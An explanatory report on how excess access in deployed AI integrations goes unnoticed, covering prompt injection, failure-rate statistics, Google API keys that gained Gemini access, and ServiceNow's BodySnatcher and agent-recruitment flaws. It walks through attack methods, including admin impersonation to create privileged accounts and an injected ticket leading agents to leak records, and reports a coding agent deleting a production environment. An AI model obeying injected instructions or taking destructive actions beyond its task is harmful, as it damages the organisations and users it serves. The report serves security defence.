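# Why dangerous capabilities of deployed AI integrations go unnoticed until someone attacks them

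## What an AI integration can do beyond its task, and why normal use does not show it

An AI integration is an AI model connected to data, tools or credentials in a working product or organisation. A language model on its own only produces text, but the software around it can act on that text. When the model's output contains a request to open a file or send an email, the software carries it out. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Microsoft had announced assistants for its search engine and office suite, and ChatGPT had gained plugins. Greshake, Endres and colleagues were already arguing in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that safety evaluation had fallen behind.

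Organisations often give an AI integration more access than its task requires. The extra access can go unnoticed for a long time, because people who use the product for its intended purpose have no reason to use it. Whoever finds it tends to be someone looking for it, such as a security researcher or an attacker.

### An invented office assistant

An imaginary firm of 200 people installs an office assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the firm's files and sends messages. Its job is only to summarise the morning's mail, find the documents a message refers to and remind colleagues of deadlines. The administrator who sets it up picks a ready-made mail connector, which can also delete messages and write to any address. For the file search, the administrator uses a service account (a login for software rather than a particular person) with access to every shared folder, including payroll.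 With this setup, the assistant works as intended on the first day.

The model's abilities, the access it has and the firm's use of it are easy to confuse. The model can read, write, follow instructions and chain several tool calls into a plan. Its granted access is every permission the integration holds, whether used or not. The firm uses it for the short list of chores above. Excess capability is anything the granted access lets the integration do that its intended task does not need. In the imaginary firm, this includes deleting mail, writing to strangers and opening the payroll folder.

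The model's own ability still matters, because a permission has no effect until the model is able to use it. If M is the set of actions the model can competently carry out, G the set its access allows and T the set the task needs, then excess capability is the part of M ∩ G that falls outside T. This excess can grow without any change in permissions. For example, the supplier might swap in a better model that can link a search, a file and a message, where the previous model lost track of the steps.

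OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model software, describes a very similar mail assistant and groups the causes into three types. The connector that can delete mail has excessive functionality, the service account that can open everybody's files has excessive permissions, and an assistant that sends messages without a person confirming them has excessive autonomy.

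In practice, T is the hard term to determine, because the firm may need a permission for its yearly audit even if nobody used it last month. Still, the surplus is probably large wherever an integration inherits an employee's login. Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports a study in which workers left 96% of their permissions unused over 90 days.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

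Excess capability matters more because an integration can be made to take instructions from people it does not serve. Prompt injection does this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the model's own interface. In the indirect form, the text arrives in content the model reads as part of its work, such as an email, so the attacker needs no account on the system. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form in February 2023 and listed personal assistants that read mail, access personal data and send mail among the likely targets. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", uses it more narrowly in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), where he reserves it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He uses "jailbreaking" for cases where users trick a model directly into saying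 something embarrassing.

When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the mail, the software combines the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the emails into one long text. The model extends that text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). If one of the emails contains an instruction, the most likely continuation may be a tool call that carries it out. The software then runs the call with the assistant's credentials.

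*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application. The title compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fully prevent that attack because a database can keep commands strictly separate from data, but a language model has no such separation inside it. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, or they can label the input as data, but these measures only reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, and David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

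Decades earlier, security engineers had named this situation the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using authority that the program has and they lack. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to the compiler's home directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

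Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given write. The output routine was correct when its author wrote it, and it "became wrong when we added home files license", as Hardy puts it. To catch the problem in advance, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The danger began when the compiler's permissions changed, but nobody noticed it until a customer typed the wrong file name. The undiscovered period is the time between a dangerous capability coming into existence and its first known report or exploitation. Throughout this period at Tymshare, customers could compile programs without seeing anything wrong.

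Hardy's preferred fix for the compiler problem was a design in which a program holds a separate token for each file. The token both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so a customer can hand over only the access they already have. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they have no equivalent fix, since the words of both masters reach the model as one text. Designers can, however, reduce the model's authority. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. In the imaginary firm, the assistant would then lose access to the payroll folder whenever it opened mail from outside.

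How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on which capabilities an integration combines. Willison singles out the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An assistant with all three can take in an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it away. The office assistant has all three because it reads mail from strangers, searches private documents and sends messages. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. External communication is easy to underestimate, though, because a request to load an image from a website can carry data, and so can a link that the user clicks. Willison lists 17 cases in named products between April 2023 and June 2025, and reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Blocking that route leaves the model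 as vulnerable to injected instructions as it was before.

A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time can easily miss such a combination, because each permission looks reasonable alone. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, makes these combinations harder to spot because it encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers, and then no supplier sees the whole set.

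Willison's combination describes only the risk of theft. An assistant that cannot send data out can still delete a mailbox, and Hardy's compiler destroyed the billing records without sending anything anywhere. An assistant that answers customers' emails using customer files needs all three powers for the task, so a company that deploys one is exposed even if every permission is justified.

### Why normal use is a poor test

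Normal use means the requests that ordinary users make for the intended task. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use because users do not usually try improper ones.

In the imaginary firm, an employee asks for the documents on a certain contract, and the assistant finds and summarises them. The summary could have been identical if the administrator had limited the search to project folders. Only a request for something like the salary list would reveal the difference, and most employees never make one. When the assistant has too little access, however, a search fails, somebody complains, and the administrator widens the permission. Complaints therefore push only towards wider access. Security Buzz notes that organisations rarely revoke the permissions they granted to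 unblock a project.

Logs are of limited help. A typical entry records that the service account opened a file and that the system allowed it. The entry looks the same when the assistant opens a payroll file on an attacker's instruction, because the access is within its permissions. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and watching for failed calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack before it works. This is good advice, but it works best where access is narrow, because an integration that is allowed to open everything generates few failed calls. Since logs cover only what has happened, the firm would need a capability inventory to know what could happen. This is a maintained record of what each integration can read, change, call and send, and under whose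 identity.

Normal use occasionally exposes excess capability by accident. OWASP lists ordinary model errors, along with prompt injection, among the triggers of damage. Security Buzz describes a December 2025 incident, with no attacker involved, in which Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, was supposed to fix a minor bug but deleted and recreated a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. But accidents mostly reveal capabilities that an assistant can reach with one wrong step. An assistant is much less likely, by chance, to read a stranger's email, open the payroll folder and then write to an outside address.

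### What 10,000 clean sessions establish

Suppose the firm runs a pilot and counts 10,000 sessions without a failure. In staged exposure, a firm opens a system to users, data or powers in steps, with a check before each step, and a pilot without failures is an obvious check to use. How much does such a pilot prove?

If each session fails independently with probability p, the chance of n sessions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 sessions without a failure, the bound is about 0.03%, or one session in 3,300.

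Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, pairs the rule with a question about how thorough the methods of detection were. That question applies equally to software. A session counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If nobody checked where the messages went, ten thousand sessions put no upper limit on how often leaks happen.

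Even at face value, a 0.03% bound on the failure rate allows about three failures per working week if 200 employees each make ten requests a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a small beta test can find no failures and some can still appear after release, even when the kind of request stays the same, because there are so many more requests.

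Examining more ordinary traffic helps to find rare failures, but only up to a point. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI audited about 700,000 samples of ordinary ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of model misbehaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and found none. This ruled out only kinds more frequent than roughly 0.003%. The rule of three alone would give 0.0004%, but they assumed that their audit was sure to catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for several unknown kinds at once. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

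All these bounds hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample, and for security, this condition matters more than sample size. The failure rate from prompt injection is q × s, where q is the share of sessions in which the assistant meets an injected instruction and s is the chance that the instruction works. Ten thousand sessions without a failure bound only this product, not s itself. If nobody has yet sent the firm an email containing an injected instruction, q is zero and s could be anything up to 1, but an attacker can raise q at will by sending such emails.

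Williams and colleagues say that their estimates depend on the traffic they sampled, and that new tools and connectors can shift that traffic. Their ChatGPT sample also left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with file attachments, where much of the integration risk would be. A good result in one integration does not carry over to another integration of the same model. VentureBeat reported an attack that failed in all 200 tries against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment but succeeded on 17.8% of first tries when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards.

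### An attacker who can try again

Adversarial probing is the deliberate search for inputs or routes that make a system do what it should not. Thieves do it, and so do red teams, the people or programs that an organisation commissions to attack a system and find its weaknesses. Outsiders also do it in response to a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for valid reports of weaknesses within a stated scope. Unlike the pilot's users, all of these groups choose their inputs to make the system misbehave, and they can usually try again if an attempt fails.

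If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.5%, which might look respectable in a test report, that chance is about 39% after 100 tries, passes 50% at the 139th, and reaches about 99% after 1,000. An attack success rate, meaning successful attacks divided by attempts, is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states what counted as an attempt. The same system's rate would be 0.5% if each message counted as an attempt and about 39% if each campaign of 100 messages did.

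The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that every one has the same p. Neither is quite true in practice. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out what happens when targets differ. Their subject was jailbreaking, so a target was a harmful request that the model ought to decline. Some requests got through easily and others hardly ever, and they treated tries as independent only once the target was fixed. In that situation a single average p overstates what persistence achieves, as a made-up comparison shows:

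| Tries per target | Every target gives way 0.5% of the time | Half give way 1% of the time, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

A tester who made one try per target could not tell these two systems apart. Feng and colleagues let the chance that a try succeeds vary smoothly between targets, following a beta distribution (a family of curves for probabilities). They derive that, for large n, the share of targets still unbroken after n tries shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), where a small α means that many targets are close to immune. With α = 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, each doubling of the number of tries breaks about a quarter of the remaining targets.

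An attacker who learns from failures can make the formula err the other way, by underestimating success. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, shows both errors. Up to 64 successive revisions raised success against GPT-5.5 from 0.49% of tasks to 65%, compared with the 27% expected from independent tries. Against Claude Sonnet 5, success rose from 2.05% to 31%, compared with an expected 73%. The formula is useful as a reason to distrust small per-try rates, but it is poor for forecasting.

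Defenders can also lower the attacker's chance of success by cutting the series of tries short. Suppose each failed try carries a 5% chance that the firm notices and shuts the attacker out. With p = 0.5%, the chance of a success before that happens is p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − 0.05)), or about 9%, down from 99%, however many tries the attacker had planned. This depends on the firm being able to see the failures and on the attacker not coming back under another name. An attacker who can buy the same product may also rehearse on a private copy, in which case the firm's logs may contain only the successful try.

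## Google's public API keys that gained access to Gemini

A Google API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that an online service knows which customer's project to bill. For years, Google told developers that they could leave some of these keys in public web pages, and many did. Later, the Gemini API, through which programs use Google's Gemini models, began accepting the same keys. Anyone who copied one from a web page could then run Gemini at the owner's expense and reach data the owner had stored in the Gemini API, without tricking a model or making repeated attempts.

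### How a map key became a Gemini key

Google's old advice to treat API keys as public made sense. A website that shows a Google map has to send its key to every visitor's browser, so the key cannot be secret. Google's Maps documentation told developers to paste the key into the page, and the security checklist for Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, said that API keys were not secrets. A key identified a project but did not unlock private data. Firebase protects data with separate access rules (Abbi Labs, *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, 2026).

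In February 2026, Joe Leon described how existing Google API keys could gain access to Gemini in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, written for Truffle Security, a company that makes a scanner for leaked credentials. Google Cloud groups a customer's services into projects, and the customer enables each API separately for each project. Suppose a developer created a Maps key three years ago and put it in the company's website, and last month a colleague enabled the Gemini API on the same project for an internal prototype. From then on, the Maps key also worked for Gemini. Google showed no warning, asked for no confirmation and sent no email.

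Owners could have prevented this by limiting their keys to specific APIs. But the Google Cloud console created keys without this limit by default, and showed only a general warning about unauthorised use. Owners could also limit a key to requests from their own website, which helps less because a script can fake the header that identifies the website.

### What Truffle Security found

To see how common the problem was, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages. It found 2,863 live keys that could access Gemini. Willison (2026) adds that the company verified the keys by asking the Gemini API for its list of available models. This request confirms that a key works without opening any files, so the count doesn't measure how many of the projects held anything private.

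According to Leon, a stranger with a working key could access the owner's uploaded files and cached content, which is material a developer stores for the model to reuse. The stranger could also run up thousands of dollars in charges per day on one account, or exhaust the owner's quota and stop the owner's own Gemini services from working.

The keys belonged to major financial institutions, security companies and recruiting firms, among others, and several were Google's. Leon used the Internet Archive to trace one of Google's keys and found that it had been in the source code of a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Nothing on the page used generative AI. When Truffle Security tried the key, the Gemini API returned its list of models.

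The true number of exposed keys was probably higher, since the search covered one crawl and no mobile apps. PPC Land reports that Quokka, a mobile security firm, scanned 250,000 apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them, including more than 35,000 different keys. That count covers Google keys of every kind, but only those in projects with Gemini enabled would have posed this danger.

### Google's response

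Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Truffle Security objected and sent examples from Google's own websites. On 2 December, Google changed the report's category from "Customer Issue" to "Bug", raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December, Google had started to cut exposed keys off from Gemini. On 13 January 2026, it settled on the classification "Single-Service Privilege Escalation, READ". Privilege escalation means someone gains more access than they should have. Google was still working on the underlying cause when the 90-day disclosure window ended on 19 February.

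Google made the general fix in steps. On 7 May 2026, it began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been dormant. On 19 June, 210 days after the report, the Gemini API stopped accepting any unrestricted keys, as Google confirmed on its developer forum. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds that the Cloud console now requires at least one API restriction on every new key.

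Google also introduced authorisation keys, a new type of credential. Each key acts under the identity of a particular service account and by default works only for Gemini. According to Google's documentation, the older "standard" keys do not identify a caller, which limits how finely Google can control their access. However, requests made with the new keys do not appear in the service account's usage metrics.

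Google planned to go further and reject all standard keys, including restricted ones, in September 2026, but it probably did not. Its documentation still announced the change in early September, but the notice disappeared on 26 September, according to the change log in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026). Google could have removed the notice because the change had gone through, but Abbi Labs' guide of 29 November, which draws on Google's documentation, lists only unrestricted standard keys as rejected. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's announcements, has no entry between 27 October and 3 December about a cut-off, although it records much smaller changes. Google may have postponed the plan or dropped it.

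The June change matters more for this flaw, because enabling Gemini on a project no longer gives the project's Maps key access to it. A public key still works for Gemini if its owner has explicitly added Gemini to the key's list of permitted APIs. Abbi Labs describes this happening in apps that people build with AI coding tools, where the coding agent finds the Firebase key already in the code, reuses it for Gemini and adds Gemini to the key's list.

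### Sudden bills

Many developers reported large, unexpected Gemini bills in 2026. Truffle Security attributes several of them to the flaw, including one of $1 million that a developer described in its chat community. A bill shows that somebody used an account, but not how they gained access. To blame the flaw for a bill, one would want to know that the owner had created the key for another service and published it, that somebody later enabled Gemini, and that the charges came through that key.

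The closest match is *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a forum post by the owner of a family tyre shop in Brazil. In 2021 the owner created an unrestricted key for the map on the shop's public website. In late 2025 they made a small internal app for classifying tyres with AI Studio, Google's tool for building with Gemini. AI Studio asked to enable the Gemini API, and the owner agreed. The shop's cloud bill was usually about $44 a month, but on 10 June 2026 Google charged the owner's card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending. The flaw had then been public for more than three months, and the general block on unrestricted keys was due nine days later.

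The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* reports that a developer named Danan, who had exposed a Maps key on Google's advice, received a bill for $10,138. Almost all of it was for generating video and images with services Danan had never used.

Two other cases fit the pattern less neatly. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* describes an unrestricted Maps key from November 2018, long before Gemini. But the project never reached production, so it is less clear how a stranger got the key. In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, the charges went through an unrestricted Firebase key soon after the owner enabled an AI feature on a project previously used only for logins. The key's access did grow in the way Leon describes, but the owner was deliberately adding AI to the same app.

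The best-known bill came from a small software company that normally spent $180 a month on Gemini and ran up $82,314 in 48 hours. Truffle Security also cites this case, but it is among the weakest evidence that public keys gained access to Gemini. Tom's Hardware describes the suspected theft of a Gemini key, which would have been secret from the start, and dev.ua reports conflicting claims about whether the developers had themselves uploaded the key to a public code repository.

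Similar bills can have different causes. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* traces one to a forgotten key in a project that the customer had published from AI Studio. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a wider criminal trade in stolen access to AI models. Yue's *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (2026) describes a $600 bill that first looked like a possible key theft but was caused by Google's own web crawler, which kept loading a demo page that called Gemini on every visit.

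According to TechRadar, researchers at the security firm CloudSEK name the changed status of public keys as the root cause of such incidents. Together, the reports make it very likely that attackers exploited the flaw. They are not enough to estimate how often this happened, because most are the victims' own accounts and the reports involving the largest sums give the least detail.

These reports also cover only one kind of harm, which is unexpected charges. Owners noticed the attacks because they led to large bills, and even then the warning came late. One developer in TechRadar's report revoked a key within minutes of a billing alert, but Google's billing system lagged behind actual use, and the bill reached about $15,000. Someone who only read stored files would have added almost nothing to the bill, so the lack of reports of stolen data is weak evidence that nobody took any.

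### Why a test at launch would have missed it

In the tyre shop's case, the website and the key stayed the same from 2021 to 2026. The change was in what Google's servers would accept. If L is the set of APIs that a key's settings permit and E(t) is the set that the project has enabled at time t, the key can call

G(t) = L ∩ E(t).

For an unrestricted key, L contains every API, including future ones, so G(t) equals E(t). If the shop had hired an expert in 2021 to test the key against every Google service, the expert would have correctly found that it could load maps but not reach Gemini. The key's access expanded when E(t) grew in late 2025.

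Two decisions created the danger, and neither changed the website. Google decided that Gemini, which holds private data, would accept a type of key that Google had told people to publish. Later the owner enabled Gemini for another purpose. In a larger organisation, the person who enables Gemini may not know about the website's map, and the web team has no reason to rerun its tests because it has released nothing. Visitors still see the map, so normal use doesn't reveal the problem either. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare became dangerous in much the same way.

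A reviewer in 2021 could still have seen from the key's settings that it had no API restrictions, and a cautious one might have objected to a permission with no upper limit. Testing the key would have shown nothing wrong, so the reviewer would have had to read the settings and ask what they would allow in future. Limiting the key to Maps would have kept L constant, and enabling Gemini would then have made no difference. Without such a limit, the owner would have had to re-check the key's access whenever the project changed.

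How long the access went unnoticed varied by project, because a key gained access when somebody enabled Gemini in its project. The Google key that Leon traced gained access at some point after February 2023, and this went unnoticed until Truffle Security tested the key in late 2025.

### Vulnerability, misconfiguration or design decision

Google first treated the behaviour as a design decision, with some justification, since the system followed its own rule that an unrestricted key works for every API the project has enabled. A reply from Google's side in the *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* thread describes this "cross service capability" as an ordinary property of keys from other parts of Google Cloud. It also advises developers to avoid putting keys in code that runs in the browser, which is hard to reconcile with the instructions for Maps.

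Leon argues against blaming customers because the key was harmless when the developer published it and became a secret afterwards, without notice. Others might call it a misconfiguration, since customers could have restricted their keys and Google's security guidance for Maps recommends API restrictions. But a developer who followed the setup instructions and accepted the default ended up exposed, and so did Google's own engineers, which makes it difficult to blame carelessness among customers. Even after Google emailed owners about the June deadline, some could not tell which keys Google meant. In the forum thread *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, one owner reported searching every project in the organisation and finding no unrestricted keys.

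Leon calls it a vulnerability and cites two entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, one for insecure defaults and one for incorrect assignment of privileges. That term seems to best describe what happened before June 2026. The design was reasonable while keys only identified projects, but it became a vulnerability when Google let Gemini accept those keys. Only Google knew both that millions of web pages might contain such keys and that the new service would hold private data. "Misconfiguration" fits the cases still possible since June, in which somebody manually adds Gemini to a public key's list.

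As long as Google classed the behaviour as intended, it had no reason to fix it, and each customer would have had to discover the problem alone. Google could still treat owners who had already lost money as ordinary customers with a large bill. It told Danan that it had found no evidence of fraud, and at the time of The Register's report it had refused a refund.

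## ServiceNow's AI agents and the old chat interface that could command them

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform that organisations use for internal work such as IT support, human resources and procurement. SecurityBrief US reports that 8,400 businesses use it. In October 2025, Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, reported that a stranger who knew an administrator's email address could pose as that administrator and give orders to the platform's AI agents. The orders went through an interface that ServiceNow had built for an older chatbot.

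### How the chatbot's interface came to reach the agents

Virtual Agent, the older chatbot, matches a user's request to a "topic", a workflow that a developer wrote in advance, and runs it. A topic might reset a password or file a support ticket. The chatbot can only follow the paths in its topics. Now Assist AI Agents, the newer product, gives a language model an objective and a set of tools, and the model plans its own steps. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* mention workflows that draft resolution plans and work plans.

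Many employees talk to Virtual Agent from Slack or Microsoft Teams and never open ServiceNow. Their messages arrive through the Virtual Agent API. According to AppOmni's account of the flaw, each outside connection has a "provider", a record containing the settings for two checks. One check is on the connecting program, which may have to present a fixed secret that works like a password. The other matches the sender to a ServiceNow account, which ServiceNow calls auto-linking when it happens automatically.

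ServiceNow later prepared to let other companies' AI agents hand tasks to its own, using Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). It added new providers and built a new interface that required a login. After a login, the software rewrote each request in the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue, where an internal topic started the agent. But that topic also accepted messages from the older Virtual Agent API, which did not require senders to have an account. The new interface would have correctly rejected a tester who tried it without logging in.

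### Why each part looked tolerable alone

Costello called the flaw BodySnatcher, and its number in the public catalogue of security flaws is CVE-2025-12420. It had three parts.

ServiceNow had shipped the new providers with the same fixed secret for every customer, so anyone who learned the secret could send messages to any customer's system where those providers were active. This was bad practice, but the secret alone gave the sender no privileges, because ServiceNow still treated the sender as an unidentified outsider.

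Auto-linking then identified the sender by email address, with no second check such as a code from a phone. This is convenient, and fairly safe if the message really comes from a chat service that has already logged the employee in. But all customers shared the same secret, so the message could come from anybody.

Costello judges that these two faults alone carried "relatively minimal" risk. An attacker could write to a company's support staff in an employee's name but could not see the answers, which went to a preset address. That judgment may be a little generous, since a support worker who believes such a message can do real damage, though the attacker would have had to fool that worker first.

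The third part was an example agent that came with the application and was useful for demonstrations. It could create records in any table, including those where ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles. The agent was limited by the permissions of whoever was using it, so an ordinary employee could not use it to become an administrator. But Costello, posing as an administrator, had the agent create a new account and give it full administrative rights, and then logged in.

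A message can cause an action only if the apparent user may take it and the software's tools allow it. The chatbot's tools covered a short list of topics, so even an administrator's stolen identity achieved little. The example agent's tools allowed a very wide range of actions, but an honest employee had permission to take few of them. Someone reviewing either the permissions or the tools could reasonably assume that the other would limit the damage. BodySnatcher let the attacker choose which user to impersonate and use the agent's tools with that user's permissions.

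The agent also made up for the attacker's inability to see replies. Giving a new account a role requires the account's internal identifier, which the attacker could not read. The agent had the identifier because it had just created the account, so it could create the account and assign the role from one request. A confirmation step did not prevent this in the demonstration, because Costello authorised the role assignment with another message sent as the impersonated administrator.

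MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), classes the weakness as "execution with unnecessary privileges". The same catalogue of weaknesses has entries for hard-coded credentials and faulty authentication, which would fit the first two parts better. ServiceNow chose the class, and the record gives no reason, but the choice is consistent with the view that excess capability turned a modest login flaw into a critical one. ServiceNow's fix addressed both the login flaw and the excess capability by replacing the secret and removing the example agent.

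### A route that almost nobody used

An agent only had to be active to run outside testing. Before Costello's report, people who worked with ServiceNow generally believed that somebody also had to deploy it to a suitable chat channel. A customer who had installed the application but never made the example agent available to anyone would reasonably have considered it unused. ServiceNow's *Now Assist and agentic AI release notes* (2025) also warn that some agents are on by default.

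The route served a feature that had barely launched. In ServiceNow Community's *Does ServiceNow Support A2A yet?* (2025), a customer asked where to find it. Someone replied on 21 October, two days before Costello's report, that it would be generally available in December. Some customers may have had it sooner, because ServiceNow listed a separate add-on with A2A support for an earlier version of the platform. Even so, very few people had a legitimate reason to send an agent anything by this route, so normal use was unlikely to reveal a problem there.

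The December release had more safeguards. According to a set-up guide by warren_chan, a ServiceNow employee, administrators have to switch on access for outside agents, create an account for them and set up authentication.

It is unclear how long the flaw existed before Costello found it. AppOmni gives 5.0.24 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents and MITRE gives 5.0.26, but neither gives a release date. The last affected version was 5.2.18, so the flaw persisted from 5.0 through 5.1 and into 5.2, which suggests months rather than days. Each customer's exposure began when it installed an affected version, so the undiscovered period also varied by customer.

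AppOmni recommends that customers regularly disable agents they do not use, and ServiceNow has a screen that lists active agents that have not been used for 90 days. That screen would probably have flagged the example agent at many companies, but it would not have shown that the old API could reach the agent or that every customer's system accepted the same secret.

### The fix and the two severity scores

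AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October and emailed customers the same day. Customers who run ServiceNow on their own machines had to install the update themselves. The public record of the flaw followed on 12 January 2026. ServiceNow's fix took a week, much less than the 210 days Google spent on the problem with its API keys, but ServiceNow could change a secret and delete an agent without breaking much because few customers relied on either.

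ServiceNow scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 9.8. GCVE (2026), another catalogue of flaws, lists both scores. NVD's score is higher even though its assessment was milder. ServiceNow used version 4.0 of the standard scoring system and rated the potential harm as high both for its own platform and for connected systems. Those ratings alone give 10.0, but ServiceNow lowered the score to 9.3 because a demonstration existed but no attacks were known. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* marks this adjustment with the label "CVSS-BT", for base plus threat. NVD used version 3.1 for its own score, made no such adjustment, and treated the harm as confined to the vulnerable component.

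### What "no evidence of exploitation" can show

ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. How reassuring this is depends on how likely ServiceNow was to notice an attack. If it had probability d of noticing one, finding nothing multiplies the odds of a past attack by 1 − d. An initial estimate of a 10% chance of an attack would fall to about 1% if d were 0.9, but only to about 8% if d were 0.2.

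There are reasons to think d was fairly high. So few customers had a use for the route that any traffic on it should have stood out, and each agent run began by creating an execution plan that could leave a trace. But the platform treated an impostor's actions as the real employee's, and ServiceNow may have had little view of systems that customers run themselves. CyberScoop reports the company's conclusion but not how it searched.

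Two later ServiceNow flaws show that such statements can be informative but have limits. In June 2026, the company found unexplained queries to some customers' systems and told those customers. It believed that security researchers or customers were responsible, though AppOmni's security chief, Cory Michal, thought it too early to assume that all the activity was harmless. TechInformed's *ServiceNow issue turns SaaS patching into a data exposure test* (2026) adds that installing a patch does not reveal whether somebody read a customer's data beforehand. ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform* (2026) reports that in July a firm called Defused observed attempts to exploit another flaw, while ServiceNow was still saying that it had no information of exploitation against its customers' systems. Both accounts could be true, because an attempt can fail or target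 a machine that ServiceNow cannot see.

A statement about the time before the fix also doesn't cover later attacks on systems whose owners never installed it. On 8 November 2026, GCVE's page for BodySnatcher listed a 53% chance that attackers would try to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days, as estimated by a statistical model called EPSS.

### Agents that recruit other agents

Costello had already found a different problem with the same product, one that could be exploited without impersonating anyone. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025) covered it in November, two months before BodySnatcher became public. Now Assist agents can ask one another for help with a task. According to AppOmni, three default settings made this possible: the standard language models supported it, agents in the same chat channel automatically joined one team, and each agent became "discoverable"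 to its teammates when published.

For the test, Costello put two ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised support tickets and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a low-privilege user, who could file tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to file a ticket containing an indirect prompt injection. When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave a user administrative rights or emailed data out.

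This is a confused deputy problem, because agents normally act with the permissions of the person who starts the task, whoever wrote the text they read. Teams make it worse. If the agents' tools allow the sets of actions G₁, G₂ and so on, an instruction that reaches any one agent can potentially cause

U ∩ (G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ …).

An administrator who approves a harmless ticket-sorting agent also decides who can reach the tools of every other agent on its team. The attack runs with the permissions of whoever opens the ticket, so the attacker has to wait for someone with enough access to open it.

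ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello partly agreed, saying that it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. Customers can prevent the attack by requiring a person's approval for powerful tools, or limit its reach by splitting agents into small teams. ServiceNow can fairly argue that the feature is meant to let agents cooperate and that customers control it. But Costello found that most administrators did not know about the components that let agents find one another, so they were unlikely to change the settings. Separating agents into teams by default would have protected customers who don't read the documentation, though with some loss of convenience.

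### How far to trust AppOmni's account

AppOmni sells AgentGuard, which monitors ServiceNow's agents for this kind of attack, and advertises it in its accounts of both findings. The company gains if customers are alarmed, but the main facts about BodySnatcher do not depend on its account. ServiceNow credited Costello, fixed the flaw within a week and gave it a critical score, and NVD also rated it critical.

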